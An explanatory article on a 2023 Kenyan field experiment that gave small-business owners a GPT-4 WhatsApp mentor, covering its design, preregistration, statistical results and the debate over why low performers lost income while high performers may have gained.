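# The Kenyan field experiment with a GPT-4 business mentor

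## How the trial was run: the owners, the two groups and the timeline

In 2023 five researchers from the University of California, Berkeley and Harvard Business School ran a field experiment in Kenya to test whether advice from an AI system helps small businesses earn more. Nicholas Otis, Rowan Clarke, Solène Delecourt, David Holtz and Rembrand Koning gave about half of 640 business owners an adviser they could text on WhatsApp. It ran on GPT-4, a language model OpenAI had released that March. The other half received a written business guide. For the next two months the researchers surveyed both groups about their revenues and profits. They detected no effect on the average owner. But owners whose businesses had been doing badly before the trial did worse with the adviser than similar owners with the guide, while owners who had been doing well probably did better.

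The paper first circulated in late 2023 and has changed a good deal since. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) described the design most fully in a February 2024 draft, *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*. In a later 2024 draft with the same title, they changed their explanation of the results and renamed the "AI mentor" an "AI assistant". *Management Science* has since published the paper as *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*. The funders included the Weiss Fund, the Agency Fund and the authors' own schools, and in both 2024 drafts the authors also thank Microsoft, an investor in OpenAI.

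Earlier experiments had mostly tested AI on tasks that the experimenters chose, and often they also limited how people could use the AI or for how long. Workers with AI help wrote press releases, advertising copy, consulting memos and customer-support messages faster and better. The owner of a food stall has to decide which of many troubles to ask about, how to describe it, which suggestion to believe, and how to carry it out with little money. Otis and colleagues stress that AI-written text can go straight into a memo, whereas business advice has no effect until the owner acts on it. They thought the AI might or might not help. If most business problems are standard ones, an AI system might do no better than a book, and if its advice is confident and wrong, an owner who follows it will lose money.

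Kenya suited the trial because personal business advice is scarce there, and earlier trials in developing economies had found that owners benefit a lot from human advice. Cost also mattered, because the AI mentor cost a few dollars per owner, while most training programs cost hundreds.

The researchers randomly chose which owners got the AI mentor, so the two groups differed at the start only by chance. If the groups' profits later differed by more than chance would plausibly produce, the researchers could attribute the difference to the mentor.

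### Recruitment and the sample

Recruitment began in May 2023. The team worked with the Busara Center, a Kenyan research organization, to run Facebook advertisements across the country that offered business owners over 18 a short paid survey. The advertisements did not mention AI or a guide. Otis and colleagues give two reasons for this in the online appendix to the published paper. People who knew that others would get an AI tool might have looked for a public one, and an advertisement about AI might have attracted people with a special interest in it.

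Anyone who clicked went straight to the first survey. Those who finished it were invited by text message and email to take a second, and those who finished the second received a third over WhatsApp. Only people who completed all three could enter the trial, which screened out many who were likely to drop out later.

The team also registered several grounds for exclusion before assigning anyone to a group. They dropped people who did not run a business, would not agree to further surveys, or tried to take a survey twice. They also dropped anyone who failed an attention check, which told respondents to enter "orange" as their favorite color, and anyone who reported weekly revenue or profit above the monthly figure, or profit above revenue. The rule on weekly profit is sensible but slightly too strict, since a good week after three losing ones can leave weekly profit above monthly profit.

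The 640 owners who remained had a median age of 26, and 32% were women. College graduates made up 53% of the group, another 37% had started college but not finished, and 10% had no college education. Of their businesses, 61% were a year old or less and 64% had no employees. Food was the most common line of work (27%), followed by clothing (21%) and agriculture (19%). The businesses included fast-food joints, poultry farms and "cybershops", which sell internet access and printing. The owners came from 44 of Kenya's 47 counties, with about a fifth from Nairobi.

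The median business made a monthly profit of about 14,000 Kenyan shillings, or $90, on revenue of 30,000. Monthly profit ranged from 2,650 shillings at the 5th percentile to over 55,000 at the 95th, and a small number of high earners raised the average to 19,550.

The owners in the trial were not representative of Kenyan business owners. *Short Messages Fall Short for Micro-Entrepreneurs* (Mehmood, 2024), a paper on a separate trial, summarizes Kenya's 2016 national survey of small firms. Women owned about 55% of those firms, and the owners of the smallest ones had about 11 years of schooling on average. Otis and colleagues suggest that the low share of women in their sample may partly reflect lower business ownership among Kenyan women, but the 2016 figures are evidence against this. Their recruitment left out anyone without a smartphone or a Facebook account, and it probably reached few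 older owners with long-established firms.

The authors reply in the appendix that most Kenyans use these services, so recruiting through Facebook distorts a sample less in Kenya than it might elsewhere. That is a fair point, but people who click on an advertisement and then finish three surveys over three months are a much more select group than people who have an account. Within nine months of the release of ChatGPT, OpenAI's public chatbot, 36% of the owners already used it at least once a week, which suggests they were an unusual group. The authors acknowledge that their participants may have been more comfortable with digital tools than the average Kenyan.

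### Assignment to the two groups

After the third survey, the team sorted the owners into eight strata by gender and quartile of business performance, then randomly assigned the owners in each stratum to one of the two groups. This prevented either group from getting most of the strong businesses or most of the women by chance. The final sample had 322 owners in the AI mentor group and 318 in the guide group.

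The two groups were similar before the trial. Monthly profit averaged 19,010 shillings in the AI mentor group and 20,097 in the guide group, a difference that could easily arise by chance. The clearest imbalance was that 14% of the AI mentor group worked in information technology, compared with 9% of the guide group. One or two gaps of that size are not unusual when several dozen characteristics are compared.

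The figure of 640 counts only owners who reached the second page of a short onboarding survey, which everyone had to complete before receiving the AI mentor or the guide. The first page gave only the survey's expected length and the payment, and the second told owners which of the two they would get. Those who stopped at the first page did not yet know their group, so they cannot have left because of, say, disappointment with the guide or distrust of AI, and excluding them should not bias the comparison.

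From then on, owners stayed in their assigned group whatever happened. An owner who received the AI mentor but never messaged it still counted as treated. The trial therefore measured the effect of access to the mentor. Most owners used it, but any who didn't would make this effect smaller than the effect of using it.

Competition between participants could distort the results, because one group's gain might be the other's loss. Otis and colleagues think this is unlikely because the 640 owners were scattered across a country of more than 50 million people. They cannot say whether treated owners took customers from neighbors outside the trial.

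### How the AI mentor worked

The AI mentor was GPT-4, connected to a WhatsApp number. The team did not retrain the model or change its default settings. They tailored it only through the system prompt, the standing instructions that a language model receives along with a user's messages.

Writing that prompt took months. Research assistants first asked GPT-4 basic business questions, rated the answers and revised the prompt. A team member then manually forwarded questions from a pilot group of Kenyan owners to GPT-4, and both the owners and the team judged the replies. Finally, a new pilot group tried an early version of the mentor on WhatsApp and filled in surveys about it.

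The finished prompt instructed the model to act as an expert mentor to Kenyan entrepreneurs with limited resources. When an owner asked a question, the model was to find out about the business and then give three to five numbered strategies, each with its benefits and step-by-step guidance. It was to end every message by inviting the owner to type a number for more detail or ask something new. If the owner typed "3", the model was to give three to five more tips on the third suggestion in its latest message. It was to write in simple English, or whatever language the owner used, and avoid expensive or high-tech solutions and any discussion of health, religion, politics or current events.

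These instructions affected the content of the advice as well as its format. If someone with a vegetable stall asks how to raise money, GPT-4 on its own may suggest venture capital, which is useless to them. The prompt steered it toward suggesting family and friends or a *chama*, an informal savings group.

Owners in the AI mentor group spent five to ten minutes of the onboarding survey learning how to use the mentor. They read that they would be chatting with a machine, that it had no information about current events, and that it worked best when they described their situation in detail and asked follow-up questions. They also read that "Sometimes, the advice may be incorrect or bad" and that they should think about the advice before using it. They got free, unlimited access a day or two later, and the team sent occasional reminders.

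One conversation, which Otis and colleagues print in full, shows how an exchange with the mentor worked. A milk seller who was a low performer, meaning an owner below the median before the trial, wrote that the supplier had raised prices a week earlier. The seller had raised prices too, some customers had left, and the seller asked how to make them understand. The mentor listed five ideas: explain the increase openly, add a small extra such as a packet of tea leaves, reassure customers about quality, ask for their patience, and offer flexible pricing. The seller typed "5", and the mentor gave five ways to make prices flexible, including half-liter and quarter-liter portions, a free liter for anyone who bought ten, payment plans for trusted customers and occasional two-for-one offers.

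The advice is generally sensible but not very specific to this seller. Several of the suggestions would have lowered the price per liter just after the cost per liter had risen, and nothing in the exchange established whether the seller could afford that. Under its system prompt, the model was supposed to begin by learning about the business, but here it went straight to suggestions. It did ask a fast-food owner about the business at one point in the other conversation printed in the paper. The milk seller later asked what else to sell, settled on other dairy products, and then reported that no reliable supplier had turned up and that customers did not like the new products. In a later message, the seller added that yogurt had not worked.

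The WhatsApp number was public, but the software replied only to numbers on an access list, so nobody in the guide group could use the AI mentor. They could still use other AI tools, and 38% of them had been using ChatGPT weekly before the trial. The trial therefore compared owners who had this mentor with owners left to their usual sources of help, which sometimes included other AI tools.

### The control guide

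The guide group received business-training material from the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work. The team sent them the first three of nine PDFs over WhatsApp, with a link to the rest. These owners also had a five- to ten-minute introduction and got reminders, but the team told them nothing about AI.

The material fitted these owners rather loosely, because they already had businesses and the introduction described guides to coming up with a business idea, starting a business and writing a business plan. The team told them that the same methods could help an existing firm. That is true of market research or costing, but the guides would offer little help to an owner whose chickens had stopped laying.

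That was not a serious defect, because the authors wanted a placebo. The later 2024 draft gives their fullest case for sending a guide instead of nothing. They argue that any offer of help may prompt owners to reflect on their business, and that the reflection alone could raise profits. A comparison with owners who received nothing would attribute that gain to the AI mentor. The guide also guards against demand effects, where people shade their survey answers toward what they think the researchers hope to hear. Since both groups had received something meant to help, both had a similar reason to report good news. This works only if a PDF and a chatbot create the same wish to please, which the authors assume and cannot test. They also argue that written material is the "standard of care" for most small-business owners in poorer countries, so it is the alternative that a government or charity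 would want to see AI measured against.

The guide given to the control group works as a placebo only if it has no effect on the business. The authors cite earlier studies in which owners rarely used such material, and note that only one of their 640 owners mentioned the guide when describing recent changes to the business. This evidence is suggestive but weak, because the survey asked about changes in general, and an owner might read the guide and not mention it.

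They cite Mehmood's study, which supports them only in part. Mehmood randomly offered 2,820 Kenyan owners a business course of about 150 text messages, delivered by a chatbot, while another 1,880 received reminders without lessons. After three months, the course had raised knowledge of good business practices by 0.20 standard deviations (s.d., a measure of how widely a quantity varies across owners) and use of those practices by 0.33 s.d. Sales rose by 12% and profits by 15%, but these estimates were too imprecise to rule out no effect, though the younger half of the owners showed clear gains. Owners stopped engaging with the course within five months, and after twelve months all these effects had gone. The early results rest on about 300 interviews and the later ones on 2,780, so the early gains are less certain. Nordqvist (2026), in *Text-message business training helped Kenyan entrepreneurs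 briefly, but gains faded*, reports the same pattern from a version of Mehmood's paper dated November 2, 2026.

Otis and colleagues followed mostly young owners for about two months, which falls within the period when Mehmood found that young owners benefited. A course sent in small pieces, with a pause for the user's reply, is more engaging than a PDF, so the guide very likely helped less than Mehmood's messages. But if it helped a little, the trial understates the AI mentor's effect compared with no help, and part of the apparent loss among low performers would reflect a gain in the guide group.

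### Timeline and attrition

The trial ran for a little over five months. Each survey date below is the date by which half the respondents had finished. The payments were made in mobile airtime and increased over time to keep people answering.

| Step | Date in 2023 | Airtime (shillings) |
|---|---|---|
| First survey opens | May 21 | |
| Survey 1 | June 3 | 30 |
| Survey 2 | June 19 | 50 |
| Survey 3 | August 4 | 100 |
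| Preregistration | August 21 | |
| Random assignment, then access to the AI mentor or guide | after August 21 | |
| Survey 4 | September 5 | 200 |
| Survey 5 | September 26 | 200 |
| Survey 6 | October 11 | 200 |
| Survey 7 | October 24 | 200 |
| Last response | November 5 | |

The researchers preregistered the trial by filing a public, dated record of the outcomes they would measure and the analyses they would run. They filed it after the three opening surveys, so they had already seen how the businesses were doing, but before anyone had received the AI mentor or the guide.

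Each survey covered revenue and profit over the past 7 days and the past 30. The typical owner answered survey 4 on September 5, no more than 15 days after access could have begun, so at least half of the 30-day period came before the owner had the AI mentor. Any effect on the monthly figures in that survey would look smaller than it was. The later surveys were two or three weeks apart, so the four monthly figures cover overlapping periods.

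Very few owners dropped out. Of the 640, 634 answered at least one survey after treatment began and 622 answered all four. The AI mentor group lost 11 people and the guide group 7, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Otis and colleagues compare their loss of 3% with about 9% in other well-known trials. The three opening surveys had already removed the people least inclined to answer, which also made the sample more diligent than Kenyan business owners in general.

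## What was measured, what was registered in advance, and what was found

### The performance index

The trial's main outcome combines weekly revenue, monthly revenue, weekly profit and monthly profit, as owners reported them in each survey. The questions covered all of an owner's businesses together, so sales from a second stall opened on the mentor's advice would count. Revenue meant all the money collected from customers. Profit meant what remained after expenses and employees' wages, but before the owner's own pay. Once treatment began, the team asked owners to enter zero if all their businesses had closed. Zeros made up less than 2% of the answers in every later round, so closures cannot explain much of the results.

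Otis and colleagues combined the four amounts into one performance index. They first winsorized each amount, replacing anything above a chosen percentile (the 99th for their main results) with the value at that percentile, so that one owner's enormous month would not swing the average. They then standardized each amount by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, which puts a week's profit and a month's revenue on the same scale. The index is the average of the four standardized amounts.

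In the online appendix to the published paper, Otis and colleagues standardize using the guide group's answers after treatment began. Monthly profit in those answers averaged 25,699 shillings, with a standard deviation of 27,924. An owner with a monthly profit of 14,000 scores (14,000 − 25,699) / 27,924, or −0.42. If the same owner reports a weekly profit of 3,500, monthly revenue of 30,000 and weekly revenue of 7,500, those amounts score −0.40, −0.36 and −0.39, and the index is −0.39. This owner's monthly figures match the median business at the start of the trial, but the index is well below zero because a few high earners pull up the mean.

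The researchers averaged each owner's amounts over the three opening surveys, built the same kind of index from those averages, and split the sample at the median into low and high performers.

Averaging helps because small-business income is erratic. Before the trial, the standard deviation of monthly profit was 23,420 shillings, more than the mean of 19,550. Some of that spread reflects lasting differences between businesses, but some comes from a big order, a sick child or a misremembered figure. Averaging four amounts cancels part of the error, but less than four independent measurements would, because an owner who overestimates profit for the month has probably overestimated it for the week too.

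Repeated surveys help more. Suppose that any two rounds of answers from the same owner have a correlation of ρ, and that researchers average *r* rounds after treatment and use *m* earlier rounds to predict that average. The unexplained variance, as a share of the variance in a single round, is then

$$\frac{1+(r-1)\rho}{r}-\frac{m\rho^2}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

With four survey rounds after treatment, three before it and a correlation of 0.5 (a figure chosen only for illustration), this comes to 0.625 − 0.375 = 0.25. The trial would then be as precise as one with four times as many owners surveyed only once, after treatment.

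### The registered regression

The authors estimated the mentor's effect with this regression, which they had registered in advance:

$$y_{it}=\alpha+\beta\,AI_i+\gamma\,\bar{y}_i+\zeta' X_i+\theta_{s(i)}+\tau_t+\varepsilon_{it}$$

Here $y_{it}$ is owner *i*'s performance index in survey *t*, and $AI_i$ is 1 for owners assigned the AI mentor and 0 for the others. The coefficient β is the average effect of access to the mentor. Four other terms control for differences unrelated to the mentor: the owner's average performance before treatment ($\bar{y}_i$), other characteristics measured at the start ($X_i$), the stratum in which the team randomized the owner ($\theta$), and the survey round ($\tau$). The last term is the variation the regression doesn't explain.

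A procedure called double-LASSO selected the characteristics in $X_i$. A LASSO is a regression that sets the coefficients of weak predictors to zero. One LASSO selected characteristics that predicted the outcome, another selected those that predicted assignment to the mentor, and $X_i$ includes every characteristic that either one kept. The candidates included age, education, county, line of work, number of children and five personality traits. For the main estimates in the February 2024 draft, the procedure kept earlier performance, management practices, a completed college degree and extraversion. Controlling for these cut the standard error of the average effect from 0.073 to 0.056, about as much as a 70% larger sample would have.

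The data contain 2,514 answers from 634 owners, about four each, and answers from the same owner resemble each other. The authors clustered the standard errors by owner because treating the answers as independent would make the results look more certain than they are.

To compare low and high performers, the team added an indicator for high performers and its product with $AI_i$. The coefficient on that product is the effect on high performers minus the effect on low performers. Because the strata already used quartiles of performance, the team had in effect randomized separately within each half of the sample.

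### What the authors registered and what they left open

According to the February 2024 draft, the preregistration of August 21, 2023 fixed the exclusion rules, the performance index, the main regression and seven secondary outcomes. Four of the secondary outcomes were indices of management practices, time management, technology use and innovation. The other three concerned business advice: its ease of access and quality, its relevance, and whether owners felt judged for seeking it. The preregistration also specified splitting the sample by initial performance, by gender and by earlier use of ChatGPT.

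They registered four variants of the index. Two used amounts in shillings, winsorized at the 95th or the 99th percentile. The other two applied the inverse hyperbolic sine, $\log(y+\sqrt{y^2+1})$, to those amounts. This function behaves like a logarithm but accepts zeros, so a 10% gain counts about the same for a fruit seller as for a larger hardware store. In the first two variants, the store's 10% gain would count for more because it is a larger amount in shillings.

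The plan had four variants, and the authors chose shillings winsorized at the 99th percentile for the headline result. They argue that the transformation is oversensitive to zeros and to the unit of currency, and that raw amounts are better suited to studying inequality. These are reasonable grounds for using shillings, but they do not settle which percentile to use. In the draft's description of the index, winsorizing at the 95th percentile is the standard step and the 99th appears "in a separate specification".

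The split by performance was also not fully specified in advance. The authors say that they did not write down its equation beforehand, and that "in practice" they cut the sample at the median and counted weekly use of ChatGPT as frequent. This suggests that the plan named these splits without fixing the cutoffs. The median is an obvious place to cut, so it is less worrying than an unusual threshold would be.

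The plan did not cover the analysis of what owners wrote to the mentor or in the surveys, so explanations of the gap that rest on those texts are exploratory. In describing the plan, Otis and colleagues also mention no prediction about which half would gain more. They note in the later 2024 draft that earlier experiments had found that AI helped weaker workers most, so the natural guess would have been that the weaker half would gain more, which is the opposite of what happened.

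### The main results

The abstract of the published paper, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports no detectable average effect but a gap of over 0.20 s.d. between high and low performers. Low performers did nearly 10% worse because of the mentor, and high performers "may have benefited by over 15%". Both 2024 drafts stated the high performers' gain without the "may".

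The February 2024 draft gives fuller estimates. The last column of the table adds the p-values from the published appendix. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the mentor had no effect.

| | Effect, February 2024 draft (s.d.) | 95% interval | p, draft | p, published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All owners | 0.05 | −0.06 to 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Low performers | −0.09 | −0.15 to −0.03 | 0.007 | below 0.005 |
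| High performers | 0.19 | −0.02 to 0.38 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| The gap | 0.27 | 0.06 to 0.48 | 0.013 | 0.01 |

The evidence for the loss is stronger than the evidence for the gain, although the estimated gain is twice as large. Incomes vary far more among high performers, so the standard error for that half is about three times as big. (The gap is 0.27 and not 0.28 because it comes from a single regression on the whole sample, while the estimates for each half come from separate ones.)

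According to the raw averages in the published appendix, monthly profit in the AI mentor group rose 37%, from 19,010 shillings before treatment to 25,987 afterwards. Profit in the guide group, which served as the control, rose 28% over the same period, from 20,097 to 25,699. Without a control group, the mentor could have been credited with the whole 37% increase. The difference between the two groups' increases is 1,375 shillings a month, or about 0.05 s.d., which agrees with the regression.

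Profits also became more spread out in the AI mentor group than in the guide group. The standard deviation of monthly profit was about the same in both groups before the trial, but afterwards it was 34,083 shillings in the mentor group and 27,924 in the guide group. Losses among the lowest earners and gains among the highest would produce that pattern, but so would a few very good months among the highest earners.

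The reported effects changed between versions. In the first draft, from 2023, Otis and colleagues put the high performers' gain at just over 20% and the low performers' loss at roughly 10%. The gap between the two groups was 0.27 s.d. in both 2024 drafts, "nearly 0.25" in a later preprint by Otis and colleagues, and "over 0.20" in the published version. Much of this fall may reflect a change in how the gap was standardized rather than a weaker effect. The February draft uses the s.d. of incomes before treatment, while the published version uses the s.d. of the guide group's incomes afterwards, which was larger. Dividing the same gap in shillings by the larger s.d. would reduce it from 0.27 to about 0.22.

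### Gender, ChatGPT use and the secondary outcomes

The other two registered splits showed no clear differences. In the published appendix, the p-value is 0.24 for a difference between men and women and 0.52 for a difference between frequent ChatGPT users and everyone else. The later 2024 draft also reports a machine-learning ranking of owners by how much the mentor seemed likely to help them. Women were equally common in the upper and lower halves of that ranking, and the share of earlier ChatGPT users differed by only four percentage points.

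These results are too imprecise to show that gender and experience made no difference. In the February draft, the mentor's estimated effect is 0.12 s.d. lower for women, with a standard error of 0.11, so the true difference could be anywhere from about −0.34 to 0.10. Without the controls, the estimate changes sign. For ChatGPT users, the range is about −0.26 to 0.22. The results therefore can't rule out differences by gender or experience almost as large as the gap between low and high performers.

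The seven secondary indices also showed no consistent change. Time management had the lowest p-value in the published appendix, at 0.04, followed by ease and quality of advice, at 0.09. Correcting for testing seven outcomes raises both p-values to 0.30. Surprisingly, a free adviser on owners' phones did not clearly improve their access to advice.

Otis and colleagues suggest that personalized help is hard to detect with standard questions. A training course teaches everyone bookkeeping, so researchers can look for better books. But if only a tenth of owners ask the mentor about bookkeeping, the average will barely change. That is plausible, and the management index also left little room for improvement. It counts 16 practices, such as checking competitors' prices, recording every sale and setting sales targets, and owners already reported an average of 13 before the trial. Still, the registered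 measures don't show how the mentor changed anyone's profits, so the researchers turned to the texts.

### What the average effect rules out

The 95% interval for the average effect runs from −0.06 to 0.16 s.d. The February draft notes that this excludes effects of about 0.5 s.d., the size it attributes to earlier experiments on AI help with writing and customer support. The later 2024 draft lowers that benchmark to "up to roughly 0.40", which the interval also excludes.

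This is less informative than it sounds, because an s.d. of performance on a writing task is not comparable to an s.d. of business income, which is very large. The authors equate their estimate of 0.05 s.d. with a rise of 3.2% to 4.4% in profits and revenue. At that rate, an effect of 0.5 s.d. would mean a rise of more than 30% within two months, which few people would expect from any kind of advice.

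Business training is a better comparison. A meta-analysis cited in the paper found that in-person programs raise profits by 10% and sales by 5% on average, and that programs with features such as mentoring or peer learning raise profits by 15% and sales by 11%. By the same conversion, the top of the trial's interval is a gain of roughly 10% to 14%. The results are therefore consistent both with no effect on the average owner and with a benefit about as large as that of an ordinary training course. The paper acknowledges that the sample was too small to detect an effect of 3% or 4%, and it calls for larger trials because even a third of the benefit of training would be good value at a few dollars per owner.

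They also compare the high performers' 15% gain with the results of the best training programs. This favors the mentor, because it compares the half of the sample that did better with the average for everyone in a training program. They note that most training studies have not reported results separately for strong and weak businesses, so human advice may have the same uneven effects.

### The harm to low performers

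The trial appears to have made some poor business owners poorer. Otis and colleagues write in an ethics appendix that the negative results "gave us pause", but they defend the experiment. They say that Berkeley's ethics board had approved it, and that nobody knew beforehand whether the mentor or the guide would be better, though the existing evidence suggested that the mentor might help. They argue that testing it on a few hundred people was better than letting governments promote or reject such tools for millions without evidence. They also say that participants had agreed to take part and could stop using the mentor whenever they liked. Otis and colleagues add that experiments in medicine and social science often harm some subgroup.

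The argument from uncertainty is a good defense of starting the trial, but it does not address what the researchers owed the low performers once the results were in. The appendix does not mention informing or compensating them. It also describes them as a subgroup that "did not benefit", which understates a loss of 8% to 10%.

Owners were free to stop, but this protected them only if they noticed that the advice was costing them money. The researchers needed hundreds of owners and seven surveys to detect the loss, so a milk seller whose income varies from week to week would have had little chance of noticing it.

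## Why the effects differed: harder questions or different choices of advice

To explain the gap between low and high performers, the researchers examined the owners' WhatsApp messages to the mentor and their survey answers about recent changes to their businesses. In the February 2024 draft, Otis and colleagues concluded that low performers had asked about harder problems. In the later 2024 draft, they concluded instead that both halves of the sample had asked similar questions and got similar advice, but had acted on different parts of it.

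*The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the published paper, keeps the later draft's revised claim but words it a little more cautiously. The draft's abstract stated that the gap "does not stem from" differences in questions or advice, while the published wording is "does not appear to result from".

### How much owners used the mentor

The amount of use does not explain why the effects differed. In the published appendix, Otis and colleagues count 281 owners who sent the mentor at least one message, including 90% of low performers and 86% of high performers. Among those who used it, low performers sent an average of 18.7 messages and high performers 15.5, but one low performer sent 402. The median was 9 for low performers and 8 for high performers. Nearly a third of the messages were just a number. The median user in each group received 15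 suggestions. This is light use over two months, given the size of the estimated effects on income.

Two research assistants read all 4,810 messages and set aside numbers, fragments, homework assignments and questions about other subjects, such as how to quit smoking, which left about 1,400 business questions. They rated the quality of each question as low, medium or high, based on how clear it was and how much it revealed about the business. The average ratings were nearly the same for low and high performers.

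### The case for harder questions

Low performers had weaker businesses by definition, so they may have brought the mentor harder problems. Advice can do little for a farm in a drought or a shop that needs capital its owner cannot raise. Following advice also usually costs money, so a change that does not raise sales lowers profit. If this explanation is right, low performers lost money because they spent it on problems that the mentor's advice could not solve.

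To test this, Otis and colleagues needed a measure of difficulty. They used an OpenAI model to turn each question into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. They then wrote two benchmark questions on the same topics. One came from an imaginary owner with almost no customers, expenses above income and no way to raise capital. The other came from an owner whose business was doing well and who wanted to hire, borrow and expand. If **q** is the embedding of an owner's question, **s** that of the struggling benchmark and **h** that of the healthy one, the difficulty score is

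$$d(\mathbf{q})=\frac{(\mathbf{q}-\mathbf{h})\cdot(\mathbf{s}-\mathbf{h})}{\lVert\mathbf{s}-\mathbf{h}\rVert}$$

which is the question's position along the line from the healthy benchmark to the struggling one. The team then standardized the scores.

The score seems to measure distress more than difficulty. The ranking does look sensible at the extremes. A hotel owner who was losing money whatever changes he or she tried is near the top, and an owner with 20,000 shillings to spend on a second location is near the bottom. But a poultry farmer whose hens had stopped laying scored at the 98th percentile, though the cause could be as simple as poor feed. A hardware dealer thinking of expanding to the next town scored at the 1st percentile, though expanding that way is one of the riskier things a small business can do.

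Among the 695 questions of at least 14 words, high performers' questions scored 0.25 s.d. lower than low performers' (p = 0.04). The evidence was weaker when the team counted each owner only once (0.22 s.d., p = 0.10). When the team included short questions, the difference fell to 0.12 s.d. by message and 0.19 s.d. by owner, neither statistically significant. The pattern was more robust when the team used each owner's exact earlier performance instead of splitting the sample at the median.

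Even the comparison by owner may overstate how much harder the low performers' questions were. The team gave each owner the score of his or her least difficult question, reasoning that someone who got nowhere with a hard problem might turn to an easier one. High performers who asked business questions sent 5.8 on average, against 4.7 for low performers, so their lowest scores would tend to be lower even if both groups' questions were equally hard.

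### The worked example

Earlier experiments had found that AI helped weaker workers most. The February draft gives an invented example in which this holds for every task, yet the overall result is the opposite. The mentor helps low performers more than high performers on easy tasks and hurts them less on hard ones, but three-quarters of low performers choose hard tasks, compared with a quarter of high performers.

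| | Easy tasks (share × return) | Hard tasks (share × return) | Overall return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low performers | 25% × 50% = 12.5% | 75% × −35% = −26.25% | −13.75% |
| High performers | 75% × 35% = 26.25% | 25% × −45% = −11.25% | 15% |

The overall returns resemble the trial's results, although low performers have the better return in both columns. (The draft gives the average across everyone as 1.25%. With two groups of equal size it is about 0.6%.)

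The logic is sound, but the measured difference in difficulty is far too small to explain the results. Suppose the scores follow a bell curve and every question above the midpoint counts as hard. A difference of 0.25 s.d. then means about 55% of low performers' questions were hard, compared with 45% of high performers'. With those shares and the example's returns, low performers would gain about 3% and high performers would lose 1%, the reverse of what happened. A split of 75% to 25% would need a difference of about 1.35 s.d., more than five times the one the team found.

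Other assumptions about the mentor's returns could explain the gap, but they would have to be extreme. If the mentor had the same effect on both groups within each kind of task, its returns on easy and hard tasks would have to differ by about 230 percentage points to produce the 23-point gap between the groups. The difficulty score is noisy and probably understates the true difference in difficulty, so harder questions may have contributed something, but they are unlikely to account for most of the gap.

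### The case for different choices

The later draft attributes the different effects to which pieces of advice the owners chose. On the narrow tasks of most earlier experiments, the AI's output was either mostly useful or mostly harmful. The Kenyan owners received a long list of suggestions about a whole business and could try only a few. If some suggestions would raise profits and others would lower them, two owners with identical lists could get very different results. A longer list helps an owner who picks well but leaves one who picks badly worse off than having no list.

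To support this, Otis and colleagues first had to show that the lists were similar. They used GPT-4 to sort the business questions into ten topics. New business ideas were the most common topic, at about a fifth of the questions from each half, followed by farming, finance and planning. No topic's share differed between the halves by more than about four percentage points. They then trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to tell low performers from high performers using embeddings of their messages. It classified 49.2% of owners it had not seen correctly, and 48.2% when it used the mentor's answers. Always guessing the larger group would have been correct for 51.8%.

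These tests rule out a large difference in what the two halves asked about, but not a difference in how hard their questions were. An owner can ask about finding customers because the shop is failing or because it is thriving, and both questions count as the same topic. The random forest was also too imprecise to detect the difference reported in February. A gap of 0.25 s.d. on a single score would let someone guess an owner's group correctly only about 55% of the time, and the 95% interval for the model's accuracy ran from 42% to 57%. In the published version, the team averaged over 100 random splits of the data, which makes the result depend less on any one split but does not add owners to the sample. The main text of the later draft does not mention the difficulty score.

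The researchers next tried to show that owners acted on the advice at all. A word that appeared in the mentor's answers to an owner was 2.8 percentage points more likely to appear in that owner's text about business changes, after controlling for whether the owner had used the same word in a question. The researchers treat this as a causal effect because the mentor knew nothing about the owners except what they typed. But controlling for the same word does not control for the subject. Someone who asks about hens will get advice about "poultry" and may write about "poultry" in a survey without having followed any of it. The researchers prefer a version that uses embeddings, which capture related words, and this version also finds a link. But it compares the embeddings one number at a time, so it may not remove the whole effect of the subject.

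### What owners said they had changed

The most important evidence is what owners wrote about changes to their businesses, because owners in both groups wrote these descriptions. In the later surveys, the team asked about new products, services and processes, and about the change that had most affected performance. About 85% of owners described a change, usually in 30 to 40 words.

To find out how the mentor had changed these descriptions, Otis and colleagues averaged the embeddings for treated owners and subtracted the average for the guide group, separately for low and high performers. They then looked for pairs of owners, one treated and one from the guide group, whose texts differed in the same direction as the averages, and printed examples from the closest 1% of pairs.

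In the examples from high performers, treated owners often credit the mentor with something specific. One who ran a cybershop and a salon got advice on "other ways of getting power" during blackouts and mentioned using solar. Another began renting out gaming accessories in a cybercafe, "following advice from your AI". In the examples from low performers, treated owners mostly describe discounts, special offers and advertising. One painted the shop to attract attention, and another put up neon lights.

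The team then counted keywords to check the impression these examples gave. The table shows the published figures. The last column is the guide group's average plus the estimated effect, so it is approximate.

| Share of owners who mention | Guide group | Effect of the AI mentor (points) | AI mentor group |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI: low performers | 0.6% | +1.8 | 2% |
| AI: high performers | 0.6% | +10.3 | 11% |
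| Discounts or advertising: low performers | 41.0% | +11.9 | 53% |
| Discounts or advertising: high performers | 54.7% | −4.5 | 50% |

Mentions of AI rose clearly among high performers, and the rise in discounts or advertising among low performers was statistically significant (p = 0.02). Treated high performers also used about 20% more uncommon words (those used by five or fewer owners), such as "peanut" and "150cc". The authors take this as a sign that these owners made changes tailored to their businesses, though some of the increase may come from words for the mentor itself, such as one owner's "AImentor".

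The researchers assigned the mentor at random, so the comparison within each half is fair, and it is the best evidence for the choice-of-advice explanation. But they call the analysis exploratory, and they built the keyword lists after reading the same texts in which they then counted the keywords. If they noticed a pattern that was due to chance, it would therefore tend to show up in the counts too.

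The keywords are also crude. The search for discounts and advertising matches any text that contains "free", "offer" or "reduc", and Otis and colleagues acknowledge some measurement error. One low performer in the guide group wrote about reducing debts and so counts as a discounter, even though they present this person as an example of someone *not* discounting. Another, in the AI mentor group, counts as one for mentioning free deliveries, which the owner said were "really working out for me". These errors probably affect both groups about equally, so they are more likely to obscure the difference between them than to create it.

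### Whether discounts caused the losses

A discount can hurt a small business. An owner with the sample's median figures keeps about 47 shillings of every 100 in revenue as profit. A 10% price cut reduces that to 37, so the owner must sell about 27% more to earn the same profit, assuming that costs rise in line with sales. Advertising also reduces profit if it brings in no customers.

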